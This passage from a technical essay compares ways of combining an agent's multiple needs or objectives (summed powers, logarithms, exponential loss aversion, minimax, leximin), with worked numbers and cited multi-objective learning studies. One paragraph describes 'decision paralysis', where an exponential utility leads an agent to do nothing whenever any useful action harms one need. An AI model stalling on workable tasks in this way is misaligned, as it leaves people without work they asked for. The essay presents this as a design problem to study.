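Pihlakas also points out that squaring errors in statistics serves a similar purpose, since it stops a fitted line from matching some data points while missing others badly. But the analogy also shows a limit of squaring, because a least-squares line can still miss one point badly if enough others lie close to it.

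Pihlakas does allow powers other than 2, exponential functions, and strict priority for some constraints, such as not killing people. An exponential penalty of e^a − 1 would protect the third need here, because the penalty would be about 22,000 points for emptying it and 1,200 for the balanced option. But the penalty for emptying a need is still finite, so with 55 needs instead of three, the agent would again empty one to fill the rest.

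### The exponent as a dial

Raising the exponent p gives large deviations more weight. At p = 1 the rule is the plain sum, and in the limit as p grows it becomes minimax, where the largest deviation decides the choice. Yu (1973), in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, introduced this approach for groups of people. It chooses the option closest to an ideal point where everyone gets the best available outcome. Freimer and Yu (1976), in *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, interpret a small p as favouring the group's total utility and a larger p as giving more weight to each individual's regret.

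*From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs* (2026) uses both the sum and the maximum in a problem where several decision-makers have to adjust their preferences until they all rank the same option first. Minimising the total adjustment can leave one person making most of it, whereas minimising the largest adjustment forces a more balanced compromise.

With the three options P = (0, 0, −7), Q = (−2, −2, −5) and R = (−4, −4, −4), raising the exponent p changes the choice from P to Q at about 1.4 and from Q to R at about 4.8. In the example with an empty need, the choice changes to the balanced option when 10^p exceeds 3 × 6^p, at p ≈ 2.15. The last column of the table shows how many needs must be at −6 in the balanced option before the rule picks the option that empties one need and fills the rest.

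| p | Penalty of (0, 0, −10) | Penalty of (−6, −6, −6) | Choice | Needs required to empty one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | empties one | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 108 | empties one | 3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 648 | balanced | 5 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 3,888 | balanced | 8 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 181 million | balanced | 166 |
| Minimax | 10 | 6 | balanced | never |

No finite exponent protects every need in all cases, because enough small improvements always add up to more than one large loss. Even with only three needs and p = 10, the rule would empty one if the alternative were (−9, −9, −9).

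In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), the economists Fleurbaey and Tungodden show that this is hard to escape. Suppose a rule never lets tiny gains to well-off people, however many, justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off person. If its ranking also stays the same when every person is duplicated, the rule must give full priority to the worst-off, even when a small gain for that person means large losses for everyone else. Summed powers meet the duplication condition, since copying every need multiplies all the totals by the same factor. But they don't give full priority to the worst-off need at any finite exponent, so tiny gains to enough well-off needs can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off one.

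Dropping the duplication condition doesn't help much if we require that the gains of some fixed number of people always outweigh one person's small loss. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, proves that this requirement is incompatible with even a weak protection for the worst-off. Applying the two principles in turn leads to an outcome that is worse for everybody. They become compatible if the gains must go to a fixed share of the population instead of a fixed number.

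These results matter less for an agent with a short, fixed list of needs, because its designer can choose an exponent p large enough to protect them. Suppose there are n equally weighted needs, and some option keeps every deviation to at most M. That option's total is at most n × M^p, and the option the agent chooses has a total no larger than this, so its worst deviation is at most n^(1/p) × M. With three needs and squared deviations, the worst deviation can be up to 1.73 times M. A need with a floor 10 units below its setpoint is therefore safe if the agent always has an option that keeps every need within 5.7 units. If the best available option only keeps every need within 6 units, guaranteeing safety requires an exponent above 2.15 for three needs, above 4.5 for ten and above 9 for a hundred.

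A high exponent has a drawback, however. Under squares, a need 10 units short pulls twice as hard as one 5 units short. At p = 10, it pulls 512 times as hard, so the agent will accept a much larger loss in the milder need for a slight improvement in the worse one.

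## Which diminishing-returns utilities stop a need from being traded away?

Summed powers put only a finite penalty on a completely unmet need, whatever the exponent. A utility function can make that penalty infinite, but many functions with diminishing returns don't.

The square root has diminishing returns but still lets a need be traded away. Suppose an animal can choose between levels of (10, 10, 0) and (4, 4, 4) in food, water and rest. The square roots add up to 6.32 for the first option and 6 for the second, so the animal picks the first and gives up rest entirely. With natural logarithms, the second option scores 3 × ln 4 ≈ 4.16 and the first scores minus infinity, because the logarithm falls without limit as a level approaches zero. The animal would then choose the second option however much food and water the first offered.

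Under both the square root and the logarithm, a unit of rest is worth more when rest is scarce. Under the square root, losing all 4 units of rest lowers the total by 2 points, and food and water can make up for that by rising from 4 to 9 each. Under the logarithm, no finite rise in food and water can make up for losing all 4 units, because the logarithm falls without limit as rest approaches zero.

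Concavity still helps, as results with the opposite kind of utility show. *AETDICE* (2026) trained agents on simulated control tasks with two competing objectives. With equal weights, the agent made progress on both objectives under a plain sum, but pursued only one under an exponential utility, where each further unit adds more than the last.

### The condition at the floor

An agent will let a need fall to its floor if the utility it loses there is smaller than the utility it gains elsewhere. To pass the compensation test, a need's loss at the floor must therefore exceed everything the other needs could ever gain. The simplest way to ensure this is a utility that falls without limit at the floor, while the utility of every other need stays finite. (If another need could reach infinite utility, the total would be infinity minus infinity, which has no value.)

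This protects the floor, but not necessarily the levels just above it. The table compares three concave utilities. In each case the animal can keep (4, 4, 4) or trade rest for more food and water, and the last two columns give the level below which it won't let rest fall.

| Utility of a level x | Value at the floor | Lowest rest accepted, if food and water can reach 10 | Lowest rest accepted, if food and water have no maximum |
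|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ln x | minus infinity | 0.64 | any level above 0 |
| −1/x | minus infinity | 1.82 | 1.33 |

The logarithm has no upper limit, so a large enough gain in food and water can make up for any level of rest above zero. For instance, the animal would accept a rest level of 0.001 if food and water both rose above 253. The function −1/x never rises above zero, so raising food and water from 4 units each can add at most 0.5 points in total, which cannot make up for rest falling below 1.33. A designer who wants to prevent nearly empty stores, and not only completely empty ones, needs either a utility with a ceiling or a maximum level for each need.

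### Essential goods and the product rule

Similarly, economists call a good essential if no amount of the other goods can make up for having none of it. A common family of utility functions for studying this has a constant elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a consumer shifts from one good to another when their relative prices change. All three functions in the table belong to this family, with an elasticity of 2 for summed square roots, 1 for summed logarithms and ½ for summed −1/x. Every good is essential exactly when the elasticity is 1 or less. As the elasticity approaches zero, utility comes to depend only on the scarcest good.

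The elasticity also determines how well an animal meets needs that take more effort. Suppose an animal starts with no food or rest and has 20 hours. A unit of food takes 1 hour and a unit of rest takes 3. With square roots, it ends up with 15 units of food and 1.7 of rest. With logarithms it gets 10 and 3.3, and with −1/x it gets 7.3 and 4.2. Under the logarithm, the animal spends half its time on each need, no matter how slow one of them is to restore. An agent using summed squares could instead ignore a need that was slow to restore until a quicker one was almost full.

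Textbooks on economic growth often assume the Inada conditions, which the economist Ken-Ichi Inada introduced in 1963. Two of them concern the slope of the function, which is the value per unit of adding slightly more of a good. The slope must be infinite at zero and shrink to nothing as the quantity grows. These conditions bear on the budget test, not the compensation test. The square root meets both conditions. If the animal divides 10 units between two needs with weights of 1.0 and 1.1, adding weighted square roots gives them about 4.5 and 5.5, and even with weights of 1 and 100, the need with the lower weight gets a little. But the same animal lets its rest fall to zero when the choice is all or nothing, because an infinite slope at zero guarantees only that a tiny first portion is worth taking, and the total loss from having none can still be small.

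A concave utility that falls to minus infinity as its input approaches zero passes both tests, as long as some division of the budget keeps every need above its floor.

Adding logarithms ranks options the same way as multiplying the levels. The products here are 10 × 10 × 0 = 0 and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Economists call the product of several people's utilities Nash social welfare, and *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* lists it among the functions that designers use to make learning systems fair to several users. The logarithm's ranking doesn't depend on units, because measuring rest in minutes instead of hours multiplies every option's product by 60. The ranking under the stricter −1/x does depend on units, because the same change would divide the weight of rest by 60. The product rule is only meaningful for levels above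 zero, since two negative levels multiply to a positive score.

### When the floor is above zero

An animal dies of thirst well before its body contains no water. Baumgärtner, Drupp and Quaas (2015), in *Subsistence, Substitutability and Sustainability in Consumption*, deal with this for a society that consumes manufactured goods and services from nature, of which it needs a minimum amount. They measure the services from that minimum instead of from zero. If S is the amount of services, m the minimum and X the amount of manufactured goods, their utility in the case of elasticity 1 is

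(S − m)^α × X^(1−α),

where α is the weight on the services. Close to the minimum, extra manufactured goods hardly compensate for a loss of services. The elasticity rises as S moves away from the minimum and approaches the value it would have without one.

Suppose each of the animal's needs has a minimum of 2, and the product uses each need's distance above that minimum. The product for (4, 4, 4) is then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If food and water rise to 10, the animal will accept any level of rest above 2.125, because 8 × 8 × 0.125 = 8. Without the minimum, it would have accepted rest as low as 0.64, which is fatal in this example. *AETDICE* penalises collapse in the same way in one of its test objectives, which uses the logarithm of the distance above a safety threshold.

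The device works only if the designer knows the minimum. If the designer sets it too low, the agent will trade a need down to a fatal level, and if it is too high, the agent may face situations where no option meets it.

### Exponential losses

Logarithms and products don't suit needs whose score can go below zero, as when a reward counts losses as well as gains. For these, Matthias Rolf proposed Multi-Objective Reward Exponentials, or MORE. Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, give the formula as

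−(e^(−x₁) + e^(−x₂) + …),

where each x is the total future reward the agent expects for one need. Every unit a need falls multiplies its penalty by e, about 2.7. With needs at 0 and 5, the penalties are 1 and 0.007, so nearly all the pressure comes from the worse one. MORE therefore behaves like a softened minimax rule.

A designer can give a need priority by subtracting a constant c from its value before applying the exponential, which creates an artificial deficit. This multiplies the need's weight by e^c, so a constant of 5 makes it count 148 times as much. Al-Husaini and Rolf used a constant of 5 to protect an agent's energy and physical health from its curiosity, which rewarded it for visiting unfamiliar places. They ran the agent 10 times for 100,000 steps in each of two grid worlds containing places that recharge the agent and places that damage it. The agent explored widely and kept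 up its energy and health, whereas an agent that simply added curiosity to its other rewards explored too much and tended to neglect its energy and health. The comparison somewhat favours MORE, because it gave energy and health a large priority.

An earlier study by Al-Husaini and Rolf (2021) found that a plain sum and a ranking of the needs both depended heavily on the exact reward values the designer chose. A version of MORE with thresholds performed adequately in every environment they tried.

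Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, designed four related functions:

- Exponential loss aversion (ELA) is MORE with 1 added for each need, so that a value of zero gives a utility of zero. This doesn't change the agent's choices.
- Split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA) uses the same exponential for values below zero and a logarithm above zero.
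- Linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA) adds the value itself to ELA, so that each further unit is always worth at least 1 point.
- Squared error based alignment (SEBA) squares any shortfall in a safety objective, such as avoiding damage, and leaves performance objectives as they are.

The designers wanted large losses to matter more than large gains without making gains worthless. The next table shows how strongly each function favors avoiding losses. All needs start at zero, then one falls by 5. The last column gives how much one other need must rise to make up for it. For SEBA, the fall is in a safety objective and the rise is in a performance objective.

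| Function | Utility of a value x | Rise that makes up for a fall of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | x | 5 |
| SEBA | −x² for safety (x at most 0), x for performance | 25 |
| LELA | x + 1 − e^(−x) | about 151 |
| SFELLA | 1 − e^(−x) up to zero, ln(x + 1) above | about 10⁶⁴ |
| ELA | 1 − e^(−x) | no rise is enough |

Under SFELLA and ELA, a need that falls from 0 to −5 loses e⁵ − 1 ≈ 147 points of utility. Under ELA, a single need's utility never exceeds 1, so it can't reach 147. Under SFELLA it can, but only when ln(x + 1) = 147, which requires x to be about 10⁶⁴. Under LELA, the same fall loses slightly more, about 152 points, but a rising need gains roughly 1 point per unit.

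The SFELLA figure looks like complete protection only because it assumes a single other need. If 10 needs share the compensation, each has to rise by about 2.5 million. If 100 needs share it, a rise of 3.4 in each is enough, because under a logarithm many small gains add up to much more utility than one large gain. An agent with many objectives could therefore accept a serious loss in one in exchange for ordinary improvements in the rest.

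### How far a need can fall under ELA

ELA limits this problem, since no need can ever gain more than 1 point from zero. Suppose there are n needs, all at zero, and one falls by d. It loses e^d − 1 points, and the other n − 1 needs together gain less than n − 1. The agent refuses the trade whenever

e^d − 1 ≥ n − 1,

which is the same as d ≥ ln n. With 3 needs, no gain makes up for a fall of 1.1 or more. With 10 needs the limit is 2.3 and with 100 it is 4.6. A fall of 5 becomes acceptable only with 149 needs or more, and then only if nearly all the others improve enormously.

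Even if the needs don't start at zero, as long as some option keeps every need within M units below zero, the option chosen under ELA leaves no need more than M + ln n below. This is because the available option's exponentials add up to at most n × e^M, and the chosen option's total can't be larger. The limit for summed powers was n^(1/p) × M, which grows in proportion to M. With three needs and an option that keeps them all within 6 units of zero, the limit is 10.4 units under summed squares and 7.1 under ELA.

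The same limit explains why an exponential penalty protects a store 10 units deep with three needs but not with 55, because 6 + ln 55 is slightly above 10.

The limit also depends on the units. Smith and colleagues allow a scaling factor c that multiplies each value before the exponential, but they left it at 1. If c is the same for every need, the extra ln n becomes (ln n)/c. As c increases, ELA moves from close to a plain sum to close to minimax.

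Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the same exponential shape from axioms. They want an AI system to look after the power of many people, which they measure in bits: someone who can reliably attain either of two goals has 1 bit, and someone with only one attainable goal has 0. Under one axiom, some losses to one person are too large to be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person. Under another, the ranking of situations stays the same when delays reduce everyone's ability to attain goals by the same factor, which lowers each person's power by the same number of bits. With several more standard axioms, these imply that the value of a person's power x is −2^(−ξx), up to a constant factor, where ξ sets the strength of the protection.

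Heitzig and Potham's result includes a counting limit much like ln n. Taking one person from 1 bit to 0 costs 1 − 2^(−ξ). Each other person who starts at 1 bit can gain less than 2^(−ξ), however powerful they become. Gains to k such people therefore can't make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is 7 people at ξ = 3 and 1,023 at ξ = 10. Heitzig and Potham concede that such strong protection may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. This defence doesn't automatically carry over to a single agent's needs, which have no rights against one another. The case for the exponential then rests on what happens to the agent when a need fails.

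### Tests in small worlds

Smith and colleagues tested their functions in four grid worlds, each with a performance objective and a safety objective. In BreakableBottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor of five tiles and has to deliver two. Carrying two at once is faster, but the agent then has a 10% chance of dropping one on the way. A dropped bottle breaks and can't be recovered. UnbreakableBottles is the same except that the agent can pick up what it dropped. In Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box quickly into a corner, where it can never be moved again, or more slowly to the side. In Doors, a short route leads through doors that the agent should close behind it.

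For comparison, the researchers used a thresholded priority rule, which raises the safety objective to a set level before optimizing performance. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every condition 100 times. They scored the agents on a measure the agents never saw, which included a 50-point penalty for each bottle left on the floor.

In 2023, the three researchers published a larger set of results, for which they also multiplied either the performance rewards or the safety rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100. The thresholded rule behaved optimally after training on the original rewards, so it could not be improved on there. SFELLA's advantage was in the mistakes agents made while learning. It did best across the widest range of conditions, and most clearly in BreakableBottles, where the thresholded agent sometimes stalled for long periods without finishing the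 task.

Rescaling gave mixed results. The researchers had expected SFELLA to cope better than a rule with a threshold tuned to particular rewards. When they rescaled the safety rewards, SFELLA did better than the thresholded rule in 5 of 16 cases and worse in 2, but the thresholded rule was better overall in Sokoban. ELA did well only in BreakableBottles. SEBA did worse than a plain sum, less because of squaring than because it assumes that a safety score is never positive, while these worlds rewarded the agent for undoing damage.

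A further experiment supports the idea that smoothness helps learning. When the values that went into SFELLA were rounded to steps of between 0.01 and 100, coarser steps generally made the agent perform worse, especially in BreakableBottles, presumably because they hid small improvements. In UnbreakableBottles, though, coarser steps in the safety objective helped slightly.

These tests have only two objectives in each world, so they are better evidence about learning than about sacrifice. The resource tasks test sacrifice more directly. In the simplest one, which Rolf had designed to test MORE, an agent moves among three tiles. A step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and removes 0.09 drink. A step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and removes 0.018 food, and a step on the tile between them removes 0.001 of each. A plain sum scores the food tile at +0.01 and the drink tile at +0.002, so an agent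 maximizing that sum does best by eating forever while its drink falls without limit. To keep both needs from declining, the agent has to spend about five steps drinking for every step eating.

Over 100 runs of 20,000 steps, the plain-sum agent settled on one resource, whereas MORE and SFELLA alternated between the two. MORE and SFELLA differed little. Over the last 5,000 steps, SFELLA gained an average of 0.98 food and MORE 0.55, a gap equal to about four steps on the food tile.

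The researchers then added a gold tile. Gold never ran down, but collecting it reduced both food and drink. When a step there yielded 0.1 gold, SFELLA collected no more of it than MORE did. They doubled the yield repeatedly, up to 1.6, with 10 runs at each value. At 1.6, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold and collected about 413 units, while MORE spent 40 steps and collected about 64. In exchange, SFELLA let food and drink fall to about −2 on average.

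MORE even visited the gold tile less often once the yield rose above about 0.4. MORE's utility has a ceiling, so after the first few units more gold adds almost nothing, and a richer tile lets the agent collect those units in fewer visits. The researchers count SFELLA's response as a success because they wanted an agent that still pursues large gains, but whether it is one depends on what −2 represents. Nothing happened to these agents when food or drink fell below zero, whereas an animal with only 2 units in reserve would have died while pursuing the gold.

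### The price of an unbounded loss

When outcomes are uncertain, a utility that falls to minus infinity lets a tiny chance of reaching the floor outweigh everything else. Suppose the animal at (4, 4, 4) can cross a river to a place that offers (10, 10, 10), but with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending up with no water. Under summed logarithms, the expected utility of crossing is minus infinity, so the animal stays where it is, however good the other side is.

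In practice, staying also carries some chance of emptying a store, so both options score minus infinity and the rule can't rank them. It treats a 1% chance of an empty store as no better than a 99% chance. The rule also fails without uncertainty when every option empties at least one store. For example, it can't rank (10, 10, 0) above (0, 0, 0), although the first is obviously better. Baumgärtner and colleagues find a related difficulty over time, where a subsistence requirement can leave a society with no consumption path that is both optimal and sustainable.

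The usual fix is to add a small amount to each level before taking the logarithm, which makes the loss at zero finite. With 0.01 added, the animal still prefers (4, 4, 4) to (10, 10, 0), but it now accepts the river crossing if the chance of losing all its water is below about 40%. With −1/x and the same addition, it accepts the crossing only if that chance is below about 0.45%. The function and the added amount together determine how much risk of an empty store the animal will accept, so the designer should calculate that risk instead of choosing the amount only to prevent a program crash.

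ELA keeps losses finite at any given floor, but its ceiling on gains can make an agent too cautious. Suppose an action would raise nine needs from zero to 100 and lower a tenth to −2.4. Under ELA, the gains total 9 points and the loss is 10, so the agent does nothing. Under SFELLA, the same gains total about 42 points, so the agent acts. The more needs an agent has, the more likely it is that any useful action harms at least one of them, and doing nothing can then score highest every time. The SFELLA paper calls this decision paralysis and suggests that the agent ask a human for help whenever its utility function rules out an action that a plain sum would have chosen and it has no other workable plan.

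## What does attending to the worst deficit guarantee?

Minimax compares options only by their largest deviation. Leximin starts with the largest deviation too, but uses the remaining deviations to break ties. ELA approaches minimax as its scaling factor grows.

Both rules refine the conjunctive rule, which accepts an option only if every need reaches a threshold. Options P, Q and R leave the animal with levels of (10, 10, 3), (8, 8, 5) and (6, 6, 6) in food, water and rest. With a threshold of 5 for each need, P fails and Q and R pass, but the conjunctive rule can't choose between them. With a threshold of 7, it rejects all three. Minimax picks R in both cases. If a designer gradually raises the common threshold, P fails above 3, Q above 5 and R above 6, so R is also the last option to pass.

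Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, do the same when training one agent on many tasks. They first require every task to reach a target score. Since that may be impossible, they instead minimise the largest shortfall.

### Why a graded "and" is a minimum

The conjunctive rule amounts to the statement "food is met and water is met and rest is met". If each need can be met to a degree between 0 and 1, the whole statement should have a degree too. Three requirements are enough to fix it:

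- The whole is never truer than any of its parts.
- The whole never becomes less true when a part becomes truer.
- Repeating a part changes nothing, so "food is met and food is met" is exactly as true as "food is met".

Suppose the need for food is met to degree 0.4 and the need for water to degree 0.9. The claim that both needs are met can't be truer than 0.4. If water were also at 0.4, the claim would be true to degree 0.4, by the rule about repetition. Raising water back to 0.9 can't make the claim less true, so its degree of truth is still 0.4, the smaller of the two.

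Multiplying the degrees is a common alternative, but it breaks the rule about repetition (0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16, not 0.4) and lets needs compensate for each other. Multiplication gives (0.4, 0.5) a score of 0.20 and (0.3, 0.9) a score of 0.27, so it ranks the second higher even though its lowest degree is 0.3 rather than 0.4.

### Counting thresholds

Skalse and Abate define an objective called MaxSat, which ranks policies by how many rewards reach their thresholds. It protects needs much less than the conjunctive rule does, although both rules pick an option that meets every threshold when one exists.

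The difference appears when no option meets every threshold. With thresholds of 7, P and Q each meet two and R meets none, so the rule ranks R below both, although R's lowest level is higher than theirs. The rule ranks P and Q equally, because a need below its threshold counts the same at 0, 3 or 5. An agent that counts thresholds would move from (6, 6, 6) to (7, 7, 0), giving up all 6 units of rest for 1 unit each of food and water. Even an agent that maximizes the plain sum would refuse this trade, because it lowers the total from 18 to 14.

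Counting how many needs are met makes sense when partly meeting a need is worthless, as with three machines that each require a certain charge to start. When the needs are food, water and rest, counting encourages the agent to abandon whichever is hardest to meet.

### The guarantee

If some option keeps every need's deviation within M units, the option minimax picks does too. Minimax never accepts a larger worst deviation in exchange for gains on other needs, and the bound stays at M however many needs there are. If an available option keeps each of a hundred needs within 6 units, for example, the worst deviation can still reach 60 under summed squares and 10.6 under ELA, but no more than 6 under minimax.

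Minimax also does well when some needs take more effort to meet than others. When a unit of rest took the animal three times as long as a unit of food, summed squares left it 2 units short of food and 6 short of rest. With the same 20 hours, minimax leaves it 5 short of each. If a need goes unserved and its level keeps falling, it eventually becomes the worst and the agent has to attend to it, unless another need is stuck even further from its setpoint.

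The guarantee limits the largest deviation, but a store can be empty at a small deviation. Suppose the food store is empty 10 units below its setpoint and the water store 5 units below. One option leaves the animal 6 units short of food and 4 short of water, and another leaves it 5 short of each. Minimax picks the second, which empties the water store. Dividing each deviation by the deviation at which that store is empty prevents this. The first option then scores 0.6 for food and 0.8 for water, the second scores 0.5 and 1.0, and minimax picks the first. With this correction, minimax passes the compensation test whenever some option keeps every store above empty.

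### What it costs

Minimax accepts any total loss across the other needs for the smallest improvement in the worst one. It ranks (−6.9, −6.9, −6.9) above (0, 0, −7), so it gives up 13.8 units of food and water for 0.1 units of rest. With a hundred needs, it would give up 683 units for the same 0.1.

Attending only to the worst deficit also means ignoring every other need. This rule is indifferent between (−7, 0, 0) and (−7, −7, −7), so it may leave two needs unserved even when serving them would make the worst need no worse. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst needs, and picks (−7, 0, 0). This matters most when no option can improve the worst need, because all the options then tie on it exactly. But leximin considers the other needs only when the worst deficits are exactly equal. If the second option improved to (−6.99, −7, −6.99), its worst deficit would still be 7 and leximin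 would still reject it. If it improved to (−6.99, −6.99, −6.99), leximin would choose it because its worst deficit would be 0.01 smaller.

According to Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, leximin violates continuity, meaning that a tiny change in one level can reverse the ranking. It is the only one of their basic axioms that leximin breaks. This matters in practice for an agent with imperfect sensors, because an error of a hundredth of a unit in one reading can leave several needs without most of their supply.

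Leximin is also hard to use for an agent that learns from a single number, because no function that gives each option one score can reproduce leximin's ranking, as *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) notes. Sorting the levels from worst to best and adding them with weights 1, α, α² and so on approximates the ranking when α is close to zero. At α = 0.1, P, Q and R score 4.10, 5.88 and 6.66, so R wins. At α = 0.5 they score 10.5, 11 and 10.5, so Q wins. *Fairly Wired* (2025) loosens the requirement instead. For dividing electricity among users, it seeks an allocation that leximin ranks at least as high as every alternative scaled down by a set fraction.

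### Hammond's equity condition

The trade of 683 units for 0.1 looks absurd, but it follows from a principle that can seem reasonable for two needs at a time. The economist Peter Hammond proposed the principle for people. Suppose two options differ only in how well off two people are, and the same person is worse off in both. Hammond equity sides with that person. In symbols, if person i has xᵢ in one option and yᵢ in the other, and

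yᵢ < xᵢ < xⱼ < yⱼ,

then x is better than y (or, in a weaker version, at least as good).

The condition places no limit on how much j may lose for i's gain. Bosmans and Ooghe describe it as approving a transfer from the better off to the worse off however much of it is lost. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) compares it with the milder Pigou–Dalton principle, which requires the gain to equal the loss. The sum of squared deficits satisfies this principle. Moving 1 unit from a full need to one that is 7 short lowers the penalty from 49 to 36 + 1 = 37. But if the full need loses 6.8 units so that the other can gain 0.1, the penalty rises to about 94, so an agent using summed squares refuses the trade.

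Applying Hammond equity to two needs at a time can justify large losses to many needs for a small gain to the worst one. Suppose one need is at 3 and ninety-nine others are at 10. Lowering one of the ninety-nine to 3.1 and raising the worst need by 0.001 counts as an improvement under Hammond equity, because the worst need gains and remains the worse of the two. If this is repeated for each of the other ninety-eight, every step counts as an improvement, so the final result must too, although ninety-nine needs have dropped from 10 to 3.1 and the worst has risen only to 3.099. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) proves that, under standard assumptions, a rule that is equitable in this sense for every two-person conflict is equitable in the same sense for all conflicts.

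Bosmans and Ooghe credit Hammond with showing that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies Hammond equity and two further conditions. The first is that improving some needs without worsening others is always better. The second is anonymity: swapping the levels of two needs makes no difference. Anonymity is plausible for people because they have equal claims, but for needs it makes sense only if the designer has chosen scales on which a 4 in food is as urgent as a 4 in rest. Any difference in importance between needs must therefore be built into the scales.

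### Sensitivity to units

If rest is measured in a unit twice as large, the rest deviations under P, Q and R become 3.5, 2.5 and 2. The largest deviations are then 3.5, 2.5 and 4, so minimax switches from R to Q. With a unit four times the original size, the largest deviations are 1.75, 2 and 4, and minimax switches to P. Under minimax, gains in other needs can never outweigh a larger worst deviation, but the choice of scale determines which need counts as worst.

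Economists have studied this problem when comparing different people's welfare. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats a requirement that a ranking stay the same under some change of scale as a ban on using certain information. For example, a ranking that must stay the same whatever unit each need is measured in can't depend on whether a unit of food is worth more than a unit of rest. The table takes results from Blackorby and Bossert's survey, applies them to an agent's needs, and adds the logarithm and lexical priority. It assumes that every need stays in deficit and that the designer keeps any weights fixed. The zero point is the floor for the logarithm and the setpoint for rules that use deviations.

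| Rule | New unit for one need | New zero point for one need | Same factor for all needs | Same shift for all needs | Same increasing function for all needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | changes | survives | survives | survives | changes |
| Summed squares | changes | changes | survives | changes | changes |
| Summed logarithms | survives | changes | survives | changes | changes |
| Summed exponentials (MORE, ELA) | changes | changes | changes | survives | changes |
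| Minimax and leximin | changes | changes | survives | survives | survives |
| Lexical priority | survives | survives | survives | survives | survives |

Minimax and leximin choose the same option after any order-preserving rescaling applied equally to all needs, even one that changes the relative sizes of the gaps between deficits, because the rescaling never changes which need is worst. The plain sum chooses the same option when a constant is added to one need's deficit across all options, because it compares only gains and losses.

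d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that this difference is what separates the two rules. They started from conditions that both rules meet, including anonymity and indifference to anyone whose welfare is the same in every option. If one can compare gains between people but not levels, only the sum satisfies the conditions. If one can compare levels but not gains, only leximin and its mirror image, which always favours the best-off, remain, and a minimal equity condition excludes the mirror image.

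Only lexical priority gives the same result under every change in the table, and a theorem of Kenneth Arrow explains why only rules like it can. In Blackorby and Bossert's version, if a continuous ranking places an outcome higher when everyone gains, and stays the same when each person's welfare scale is changed separately, it must depend on one person's welfare alone. Any rule that balances an agent's needs therefore has to compare them somehow.

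Even dividing each deviation by the capacity of its store can mislead. Suppose a full food store lasts 20 days and a full water store lasts 3. If food is half empty and water a quarter empty, food has the larger deficit as a fraction of its store. But the food will last another 10 days and the water only 2.25, so water is more urgent. An agent that has to survive would do better to compare how long each store will last.

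Learning systems often set the scale automatically. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) divides each objective by the range of values seen so far in training. This could be misleading for drives. If water has varied only between 8 and 10, and food between 0 and 10, an agent with water at 9 and food at 6 would treat water as the worse need, because water is half its range below its best value and food only four tenths. Corrado and colleagues use a more stable scale, on which 0 is the target score and 1 is the score of random behaviour. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies minimax and leximin to each group's relative improvement instead of its raw level, and notes that which of the two to use depends on one's idea of fairness.

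### Softer versions

A softened minimax replaces the largest deviation with

μ ln(e^(a₁/μ) + e^(a₂/μ) + …),

where μ sets the softness. At μ = 0.5 the rule picks R, at μ = 1 it narrowly picks Q, and at μ = 10 it picks P, as the plain sum does. It ranks options exactly as ELA does with a scaling factor of 1/μ. Blackorby and Bossert trace these exponential sums to Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, who studied them around 1970. Recent work on machine learning calls the weighted form smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, after another spelling of Chebyshev.

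Softening helps learning because it removes sudden jumps in the slope of the objective. An agent that improves by small steps follows that slope. Under minimax, the slope depends only on the worst need, so it jumps when another need becomes the worst. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) proves that its method for steering generative models improves any smooth objective, which covers the softened version but not the hard one. In its tests on a standard problem, the method also improved the hard version.

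*GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that the smooth version was the most robust of several rules when the best compromises lay on a strongly non-convex front, where a weighted sum misses them. The rule measures deviations from an ideal point, which the benchmark's agents had to estimate as they learned. Agents with drives can use their setpoints, which they already have, as the ideal point.

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) compares the mean, the hard minimum and a soft minimum for training language models. The models learned to answer medical questions, and a second model judged each answer on several criteria. The method first puts the criteria on a common scale by comparing each answer with others to the same question. Suppose an answer then scores (1, 1, −2) on three criteria. Its mean is 0, the same as for an answer scoring (0, 0, 0). The soft minimum at a moderate setting gives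 the first answer a score of −1 and puts 91% of the pressure to improve on its weak criterion.

Models of three sizes were trained five times each and tested on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions. The table gives the average scores at each run's best point and at the end of training.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Mean: best, final | Hard minimum: best, final | Soft minimum: best, final |
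|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.180, 0.154 |
| 7 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.214, 0.152 |
| 14 | 0.207, 0.042 | 0.243, 0.157 | 0.254, 0.217 |

The soft minimum helped mainly by reducing the drop in performance late in training. Its lead over the hard minimum is clearest in the middle row. At the largest size, the final scores varied so much between runs that the two may not really differ.

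In another experiment, they corrupted one criterion so that its verdicts were no better than chance. That criterion received about 2.1 times an equal share of the weight under the hard minimum and about 1.2 times under the soft minimum. Similarly, if an agent always serves its worst need and its water sensor is stuck at empty, it may keep drinking while its other needs run down.

### Learning to improve the worst need

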